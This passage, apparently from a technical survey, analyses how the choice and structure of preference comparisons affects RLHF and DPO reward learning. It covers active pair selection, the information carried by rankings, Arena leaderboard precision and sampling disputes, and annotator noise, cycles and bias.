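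By a rough calculation, the gain comes from comparing an answer more often when the best policy is more likely to give it. In a well-connected design, the loss is approximately proportional to the sum of π_i/m_i, where π_i is the probability that the best policy gives answer i and m_i is the number of comparisons that include it. For a fixed budget, this sum is smallest when m_i is proportional to √π_i, so an answer that the policy gives 100 times as often as another should be in only ten times as many comparisons. If the logarithms of the π_i are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this allocation needs about 22% fewer labels than uniform sampling. With a standard deviation of 2, it needs about 63% fewer.

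Uniform and policy-weighted sampling give the same sum, so the formula does not explain why policy-weighted sampling did so much worse. The likely reason is that policy-weighted sampling includes rare answers in very few comparisons. If an answer wins its only comparison, DPO training keeps raising its probability, no matter how rare it was at the start.

For language models, Han, Goyal and Ma approximate the design without using any preference labels. They run each prompt and answer through the starting model and take the hidden state at the last token as the features. They fit a linear regression from these features to the model's log-probabilities to get a simplified policy, then compute that policy's Fisher matrix from the spread of features among the answers to each prompt. Finally, they use an optimization algorithm to find the sampling weights that give the smallest trace.

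They first tried this on film reviews with GPT-2-large, using a sentiment classifier as the reward and a budget of 175 labels. In one version, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. In the other, they kept 175 prompts, generated eight answers to each, and chose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The baseline was the first 175 prompts in the first version and the first two answers to each prompt in the second. Since the model generates its answers independently, the first two are equivalent to a random pair.

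Han, Goyal and Ma trained policies with seven values of β, from 0.05 to 5, and plotted reward against the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimized design gave a better trade-off in both versions, across 30 independent runs of the first and 80 of the second. They show the gain as a gap between curves, not as a number of labels saved.

This result supports the heuristic more than the theorem. GPT-2-large has 1,280 features, but the pool's 1,000 pairs span at most 1,000 dimensions, so even labeling all of them could not determine every weight. The trace is finite only because the researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of the information matrix.

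The larger test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH). Han, Goyal and Ma selected 80,400 (50%) or 96,480 (60%) of its 160,800 labelled pairs. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts with the answers that annotators had preferred. The model trained on the optimized selection had the higher win rate at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures. With 500 prompts, chance moves a win rate near 50% by about two percentage points, so the consistent advantage is more informative than any single difference. But the three temperatures at each budget reuse the same trained models, so their results are not independent.

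This test is less convincing than the one with film reviews, mainly because the baseline was the first N pairs in the pool. Anthropic published the harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons in separate files, so unless someone shuffled the pairs, the first half of the pool has a different mix of prompts from the whole. A random half would have been a fairer baseline.

The starting model had also trained on the preferred answer from every pair in the training data, including the pairs outside the labelling budget. In practice, the preferred answers in those pairs would be unknown.

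Under the linear theory, a better design also had little to improve. The researchers reduced the features to 128 dimensions, and with 80,400 labels the variance formula 4d/N gives a standard deviation of only 0.08 in the reward difference of a typical labelled pair. If the gain is real, most of it probably comes from something the linear approximation leaves out.

### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

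Han, Goyal and Ma fix the whole design before anyone labels a pair. Zhao and Jun instead update a reward model after each batch and look for pairs whose order is still in doubt. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

(width of the confidence bound) − |estimated reward difference|.

The rule gives a pair a high score if the estimated difference in quality between its two items is uncertain and close to zero. If the estimate is uncertain but far from zero, the order is already clear, so the rule does not select the pair.

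Zhao and Jun's simplest example has d pairs, each of which depends on a different feature. The reward difference is ε for one pair and 1 for all the others. A method that only tries to reduce uncertainty labels all pairs about equally often, and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to order every pair correctly. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving is this large only if the hardest pair must be ordered correctly, and its order hardly matters for policy training.

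Zhao and Jun tested the rule on the HH data by training a linear reward model on top of a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They labelled 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Their rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well at first but then stopped improving, while choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference started slowly and caught up.

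They also used the reward models to choose among eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models scored the chosen answers. On average, their rule did better than every baseline at all three budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. Like Han, Goyal and Ma, they compared methods at equal budgets, so their results do not give a percentage of labels saved.

In a synthetic test by Zhao and Jun, always choosing the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference did much worse than random selection. The pool contained 60 easy pairs, which differed in many directions, and 40 hard pairs, which had small reward differences and otherwise varied along a single shared direction. The method concentrated its labels on the hard pairs and left the other directions uncertain, which created a bottleneck of the kind described in earlier sections. Zhao and Jun's own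 rule avoids this because the confidence bound widens in neglected directions.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) describes a similar approach for DPO that measures uncertainty using the gradient of the language model itself. This gradient is closely related to g in the trace theorem. The paper reports efficient learning on several models and datasets.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, report a saving in comparisons, but not over choosing pairs at random. They estimate uncertainty only for the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters when the reward model is a language model. Their method draws one plausible set of parameters and picks the candidate that is best under it. It then chooses an opponent that is either strong or makes the result hard to predict.

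On a standard five-dimensional optimization problem with simulated preferences, the method reached an older method's final error with 200 fewer comparisons. But the older method also used a different kind of reward model, so the choice of pairs was not the only difference. A more controlled test, with 38 runs in two dimensions, varied only the balance between strong and unpredictable opponents. An equal balance needed the fewest comparisons, and both extremes needed more. The goal in these tests was to find a single best point, which requires much less information than scoring all candidates.

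### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues reported a null result for active pair selection in online DPO. In this training method, the current model generates several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model trains on the labels before generating the next batch. The researchers compared random pairs with an active method that first picks the prompts where the model's answers vary most, then picks the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in the rewards that DPO implies.

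The experiments covered four models with up to seven billion parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The active method had no consistent advantage over random choice in win rate against the starting model. With a strong reward model as the judge, both methods won about 50% to 60% of the time. With GPT-5-mini, the active method did worse than random choice for Qwen3-1.7B. It also took about 20 times as long per cycle as random choice.

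The active method did sometimes prevent a large drop in benchmark scores. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with the weak reward model as judge, random selection lowered its average score on standard benchmarks by 12.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 14.1 between runs. With active selection, the drop was 0.4 points. The large standard deviation means that scores fell sharply in some random-selection runs but not in others. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

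The results with the weak judge also show why win rates alone are poor evidence. Some models won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their benchmark scores fell by more than 10 points. Training had optimized them for that judge's preferences, and a better choice of pairs would only have done so with fewer labels.

Oh and colleagues attribute the null result to the strength of modern pretrained models and the variety of the answers they generate. The method they tested may also have contributed, because it selects pairs with large predicted differences, almost the opposite of Zhao and Jun's rule, and does not check whether those pairs all differ in the same direction. The result is therefore good evidence against this method but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

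Still, we would expect random pairs to do well, because sparse random graphs were nearly as good as the best possible plan in the design calculations. Active selection can save many labels over random pairs only if the pool is uneven, for example because a few important features rarely vary. Cercola and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF for deep networks used pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and reported that this made the results worse in some tasks.

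### Changing the structure of the data

Most of these experiments change which feature differences the labels cover, and they change the shape of the comparison graph only as a side effect. Two other groups changed the structure of the data more directly.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, compared answers generated independently with answers generated as a tree. To build the tree, the model writes the beginning of an answer, continues it in two ways, continues each of those in two ways, and so on. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete answer, and many answers share their first sentences. In both conditions, they drew pairs at random from the pool of answers.

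Their theory represents answers as nodes in a network, with edges that come from either labelled comparisons or similarities the pretrained model already captures. They measure the uncertainty of the reward difference between two answers by the variance of inference along the paths connecting them, which plays much the same role as resistance.

The theory does not favour the tree in general. If answers are very diverse and the links between similar answers remain noisy, the bound for the tree is smaller by a factor of

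(log N)^(1−α) / log log N,

where α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the uncertainty within groups of similar answers falls as the groups get smaller. If the links become very precise, the bound for independent answers is smaller by a factor of (log N)^(2α/(2+α)). In the remaining cases the two bounds are of the same order. With 20,000 labels and α = 0.5, the tree's advantage is a factor of 1.4 and the independent answers' advantage a factor of 2.5. Unknown constants could easily outweigh either, and these are upper bounds, which may be loose.

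The experiments were more favourable to the tree. For each of three tasks, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 20,000 preference pairs per condition. They trained reward models on the labels, used the reward models to train language models with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Task | Independent answers, against the starting model | Tree, against the starting model | Tree, against independent answers |
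|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| School mathematics | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

A labeller who skips the shared beginning also has less to read. The average length per answer fell by 21%, from 301 to 237, but did not fall for dialogue summaries.

These are some of the largest gains in this literature, but they don't isolate the effect of the comparison graph. Choosing pairs at random gives the same kind of graph whether or not the answers come from a tree. The tree changes the answers. Two answers with the same beginning differ only in what follows, so a label identifies more precisely which part of the text was better. GPT-4 also received the shared beginning as context instead of as part of both answers.

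Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) came closer to testing the graph alone in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on comparing answers across prompts. They kept the number of labels fixed and changed only which answers they paired. The gain from pairing across prompts was strongly correlated with how similar the rewards were within the original pairs. This suggests that the gain came mostly from more informative pairs rather than a better-connected graph, which is plausible because the shared parameters already connect the prompts.

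Not all work on preference graphs is about which pairs to label. For example, *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changes the DPO loss so that it uses a whole ranking of answers at once.

### Who labelled and who judged

| Experiment | Source of the training labels | Final judge |
|---|---|---|
| Han, Goyal and Ma, film reviews | sentiment classifier | sentiment classifier |
| Han, Goyal and Ma, HH | people | GPT-4.1 |
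| Zhao and Jun, HH | people | people's labels on held-out pairs, and two reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | reward models or GPT-5 | reward models or GPT-5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Sun and colleagues | reward models with added noise | the same reward models |

No one in these experiments judged a pair because an algorithm had chosen it. The human labels in the HH data already existed, and the researchers only decided which of them to use.

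Simulated annotators who follow the BTL model have no shared bias, but real ones may, for example towards longer answers. This difference matters most for rules that select near-ties, because they would concentrate the training data where the bias is largest relative to the true difference in score. If the longer answer is worse by 0.1 in score but annotators add 0.3 for its length, they will prefer it more often than not.

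### One label or several per pair

A fixed number of labels can also be spread over many pairs with one label each or fewer pairs with several each. In the linear theory, if labels are independent, each one adds zzᵀ/v to the information matrix whether it is the first or the fifth for that pair, so repeating a pair is not wasteful in itself. However, it leaves fewer distinct pairs to cover the features.

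With 4,096 features and 10,000 labels, labeling each pair once covers 10,000 pairs, which is enough to determine every weight if the pairs are varied. Labeling each pair three times covers only 3,333, so the labels give no information about at least 763 directions in the space of weights. The difference is much smaller with 40,000 labels. In that case, if the feature differences behave like random Gaussian vectors and the two items in each pair are about equally likely to be preferred, labeling each pair three times instead of once raises the variance of the estimate for a new pair by about 30%, and labeling each pair twice raises it by about 13%.

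Someone who collects several labels per pair should keep them all, because reducing them to a majority vote loses information. When a pair is nearly even, the majority vote of three labels carries only as much information as 2.25 single labels.

Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from an experiment that varied the number of simulated labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry loss outperformed a simpler classifier, which predicts whether each answer wins without looking at its opponent, only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, getting the error rate below 10% takes a majority vote of nine labels per pair. At that rate, 40,000 labels would cover only about 4,400 pairs, so changing the loss uses the labels far more efficiently than repeating them.

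Public datasets are poorly suited to testing this trade-off. In Zhao and Jun's HH experiment, for example, each pair has one fixed label, so labeling it again would give the same answer. But their synthetic pool has 100 pairs, so 20,000 labels average 200 per pair.

A few repeated labels are still useful for measuring how much annotators disagree. When every pair has a single label, a reward model's error on a held-out pair may come from the model or from the annotator. Collecting a second, independent label on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would estimate the rate of disagreement to within about 1.5 percentage points. For a dataset of 40,000 labels, this would add 2.5% to the labeling cost.

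## Observed preference datasets and model leaderboards as comparison graphs

The number of answers annotators see per prompt and the pairs researchers keep usually determine the comparison graph. Few people who collect preference data choose pairs based on their resistance.

For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in 2022, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model on every pair from each ranking. Anthropic's helpfulness-and-harmlessness (HH) data, from the same year, have two answers per prompt, so each prompt contributes one edge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* counts HH among the first generation of general-purpose preference datasets, and criticizes HH for using weak models to write the answers and for limited checks on crowd-workers.

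### What a ranking is worth

Two answers that annotators compare only with each other have a resistance of 1 ohm between them. If annotators rank K answers and researchers use every pair, the graph for that prompt is complete and the resistance between any two answers is 2/K ohms, or 0.22 ohms for nine answers. By the usual formula, a ranking of nine answers would be 4.5 times as informative about each pair as a single direct comparison.

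That is far too optimistic, because pairs from one ranking are not independent. An annotator who puts A above B and B above C has to put A above C, so the third pair adds no new judgement. If the annotator misjudges one answer and puts it on the wrong side of several others, all those pairs are wrong together.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for equally good answers, where every order is equally likely. The BTL fit depends only on how many wins each answer has, and the difference in wins between two answers is the difference between their positions in the ranking. The mean square of this difference is K(K + 1)/6, compared with K/2 for independent comparisons. The variance of an estimated score difference from m rankings is therefore

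**(K + 1)/3 · 8/(K·m)**,

which is (K + 1)/3 times what the resistance suggests. For nine answers it is about 3.0/m, not much better than the 4/m from m direct comparisons. A ranking does give this precision for every pair at once. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are worth about 11 independent comparisons, and the six pairs from a ranking of four are worth 3.6.

OpenAI's researchers noticed the dependence when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They instead processed all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step and divided the loss by the number of pairs. Dividing the loss gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, although the ranking of nine contains about three times as much information.

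### The shape of recent datasets

Newer datasets differ a lot in the graph they produce for each prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has one pair per prompt. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for experiments, has about two. In Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), people choose the best of four answers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) usually compares one accepted answer with two or three rejected ones. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses the neighbouring pairs from rankings of three, and *TaP* (2025) uses every pair of the selected answers.

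| Dataset | Graph for one prompt | Amount of data | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | one pair | 40,476 pairs, three labels kept for each | people |
| MultiPref | usually separate pairs | 10,461 pairs, four labels each | people |
| Community Alignment | best of four | 233,319 comparisons; at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets | people |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | star | 5,386 pairs | experts |
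| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | chain of three | 150,000 rankings | company staff |
| *TaP* | complete graph | at least five labels per pair | language models |

Even with four labels per pair, the estimated score difference between two equally good items has a standard deviation of about 1, and an error of that size makes one item look like a 73% favourite. Researchers can use data with so few labels per pair only because a reward model's shared parameters combine evidence from many prompts.

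In the star-shaped dataset, the accepted answer always wins, so the labels contain no information about which of two rejected answers is better, even though the resistance between them is nominally 2 ohms. Experts wrote the accepted answer in 91% of the pairs, so a reward model could fit much of this data just by recognizing expert prose.

The chain has a different problem, because the researchers choose the pairs after seeing the ranking. Suppose one answer is ten times as good as each of two others, and annotators fill each place in the ranking according to the BTL formula extended to several options. Among neighbouring pairs, the best answer then beats each of the others by only 5.9 to 1. A BTL fit to these pairs would understate the best answer's quality however many rankings annotators supplied.

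Splitting a choice among four answers into pairs can also overstate the amount of data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands each choice into three pairs, with the chosen answer beating each of the others. If the answers are equally good, those three pairs carry only as much information as 1.5 independent comparisons.

The largest datasets rely on AI judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. Language models do most of the labelling, guided by human checks. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scores each answer separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions, instead of comparing two answers directly. Labels that come from such scores can't form a cycle, so they can't be used to test whether the judge's direct comparisons would be consistent.

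### Arena

If the items are models instead of answers, comparisons on different prompts belong to the same graph. The leaderboard Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, works this way. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, so each model appeared in about 43,000 votes on average. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 more than the next model. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a model with a 7-point lead wins about 51% of the time.

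According to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading models can appear more often. Every battle includes at least one public model. Arena lists a model once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

The scores come from a BTL fit by maximum likelihood. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a tie counts as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote counts double. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 Arena stopped computing its intervals by repeatedly resampling the votes and began using a formula based on the central limit theorem. It also began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. Alongside each rank, Arena reports the best and worst ranks compatible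 with all the models' intervals.

If we ignore ties and weights, the resistance formula gives a rough estimate of the precision. As in the tennis network, the score difference between two evenly matched models with d votes each has a variance of about 8/d. With 43,000 votes each, the standard deviation of that difference is 2.4 points. A new model with 1,000 votes has a 95% interval of about ±22 points, which is more than the current gap between first and fifth place.

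Arena acknowledges that the weights widen the intervals. If the BTL model were exactly right, the weights would be unnecessary, because an unweighted fit would converge to the same scores. If the BTL model is wrong, the scores from an unweighted fit depend on which battles are most common, and weighting removes much of this dependence. Arena makes the stronger claim that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities, but no weighting of model pairs can correct for prompts that change over time.

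### Uneven sampling and retired models

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million battles among 243 models. They found that the daily sampling rate reached 34% for models from Google and OpenAI, about ten times the highest rate for providers such as the Allen Institute for AI. Proprietary models received 61.4% of the data. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

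Under BTL, uneven sampling makes some models' scores less precise but does not favour any model. A model with a tenth as many votes as another has a standard error about three times as large. Singh and colleagues are also concerned about access to data, since providers can train on the prompts and votes they receive.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the paper assigns 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with open weights, a total of 38.6%.

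The paper's other main criticism of the graph concerns retired models. Arena had officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. They simulated 2,000 battles among seven models on a dense graph and on a sparse one. The ranking from the sparse graph had four models in the wrong order.

This simulation is weak evidence against retirement itself because Arena keeps the old votes in its fit, so a retired model's edges remain in the graph. Retirement stops new votes from lowering the resistance, but it can't raise the resistance or disconnect models that were already connected. Singh and colleagues warn that the real graph could become disconnected, which would violate Ford's condition, but they don't show that it did.

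Their other simulation shows a more serious problem. It has four models and two kinds of task, and the battles gradually shift from one kind to the other. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second, so no single score difference describes both. Retiring D halfway through changes the final ranking. The same can happen on Arena if, for example, users start asking for more code. A retired model's score then reflects the prompts users sent while it was active, and more votes on current models don't update it.

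In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its 2026 policy refers to a public list of them.

Singh and colleagues also criticized private testing, in which a company tests several variants and publishes only one. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the variant with the highest score favours lucky variants, even when all are equally good. Arena estimates this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says that new votes then reduce it to zero. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 identical variants, so Arena's estimate is plausible. Even 11 points is more than the top model's current lead. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

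### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes one would have to delete to change the top of a leaderboard. They estimated each vote's influence on the score gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. On a Chatbot Arena dataset with 57,477 votes, deleting two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both deleted votes, the second-place model had lost to an opponent ranked below 40th.

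The result reflects how close the two models were more than the quality of the votes. For a model with d votes, deleting one such upset raises its score by about 4/d, while the score has a standard deviation of about 2/√d. With 5,000 votes, deleting two moves the score by less than 6% of a standard deviation, so two models that close are practically tied.

However, Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards on which the intervals separated one leader from the rest, but deleting a small fraction of votes removed that separation. Collecting more votes does not prevent this. Deleting the most damaging 1% of a model's own votes can move its score by about 0.04, or 7 points, whether it has 1,000 votes or a million. The intervals measure only random variation, which shrinks as votes accumulate, so they do not reflect the effect of a small group of unusual voters.

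Sports rankings can be just as sensitive. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team, though it took 6 of 278 tennis matches to change the top player. MT-bench was the most robust leaderboard. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the top model, and they suggest that its expert annotators and carefully written questions made it more robust. Another possible reason is that MT-bench compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be larger.

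### Do people's choices fit the model?

The BTL model implies that independent judgements of the same pair will sometimes differ, so disagreement alone does not contradict it. If one answer wins with probability p, two independent judgements agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people agreed about 80% of the time, the rate the model predicts if the better answer wins 89% of comparisons.

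People also sometimes reverse their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. That rate would be expected if one answer in each pair had an 80% chance of winning each time, independently. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

High published agreement can come from filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But its creators collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three still differed too much. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the kappa does not measure how often annotators disagreed before filtering. Differences between the companies that supplied the labels also remained. Annotators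 from one company often gave strong preferences, while those from another, who judged the multilingual answers, clustered around a tie. The two groups also saw different prompts, so the cause is uncertain.

Cycles challenge the BTL model more directly, because it does not allow A to be favoured over B, B over C and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in human preferences to different qualities mattering in different comparisons. A cycle can also arise when every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this example, the Condorcet paradox, to show that no reward model can represent some group preferences.

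Here, the BTL fit's errors depend on the comparison graph. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives all answers the same score and is off by 17 percentage points on every pair. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the two 2-to-1 odds multiply to 4 to 1, so the fit predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. More comparisons of those two pairs would make this prediction more precise but would not correct it.

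Random noise produces cycles too. Three equally good answers form one a quarter of the time if annotators judge each pair once. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found inconsistent triples 10.8% of the time when a small Llama 3 model judged answers from two datasets, and noise alone could explain a rate like that. Repeated judgements can distinguish noise from real cycles, because under the BTL model the log win ratios around a loop add up to zero apart from noise. In the Condorcet example with 100 comparisons per pair, the sum is 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.37. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test for whole datasets. Neither method works on data with one pair per prompt, since that graph has no loops.

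Separating the groups of annotators could help. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices by a mixture of several consistent orderings. For human data, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the mixture, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. In the Condorcet example, identical annotators making noisy choices could produce the same pairwise win rates as the separate groups.

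Preferences differ greatly between groups of people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers matched the values of only 41% of people.

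This limits what a reward model can learn from comparisons. On average, only 15% of four-answer samples from the same model included an answer that expressed traditional values, and people can't vote for such an answer if it isn't in the graph. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 60% by asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values, and they used this approach to build Community Alignment.

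### Influencing how people choose

Some of the mismatch between a preference model and people's choices depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. One preference model assumes people choose the route that collected more points, while another assumes they choose the route with better decisions, even if its points come later.

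When the researchers displayed the relevant quantity next to each route, people's choices fitted the corresponding model significantly better than a control group's. Training people to calculate the quantity also improved the fit, with ten participants in each condition. The effect carried over to a new game for the model based on points but not for the one based on decisions, perhaps because participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases.

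People trained to count points gave answers that fit that model more closely, but those answers produced comparatively poor reward functions.

Both preference models use the same logistic curve and differ only in what people compare, so the experiments don't test the BTL formula itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models differ little when people judge single chatbot answers. Still, the results show that instructions can change the preferences people report while the true rewards stay the same.

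### Random and systematic error

For an evenly matched pair with k labels, the expected squared error in the score difference is about

4/k + (systematic error)².

If the systematic error is 0.2, it contributes 4% as much as random error with four labels, and as much as random error with 100 labels. Random error therefore dominates the estimate for a single pair in a typical preference dataset. The reverse is true on Arena, where even a systematic error of 3 points would exceed the random error between two models with 43,000 votes each.

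Arena, which was called LMArena when it published its ranking code, has found and corrected some errors of this kind. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles, and noticed that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. It added a term for each bias to the BTL fit. It also adjusts for answer style in some leaderboards.

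A bias that belongs to an item, such as extra credit for length, is harder to find because annotators' choices can still follow the BTL model exactly, with the inflated score in place of the true one. The log win ratios around every loop then add up to zero, so no test of fit can detect the bias.

Researchers can instead check whether annotators favour a particular feature. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested for a bias towards agreement with the user in the English part of Community Alignment. It found almost none, as the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. To test for a length bias, researchers could ask people to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in length. Developers would still have to decide whether a preference for the longer version is an error or something the reward model should learn.
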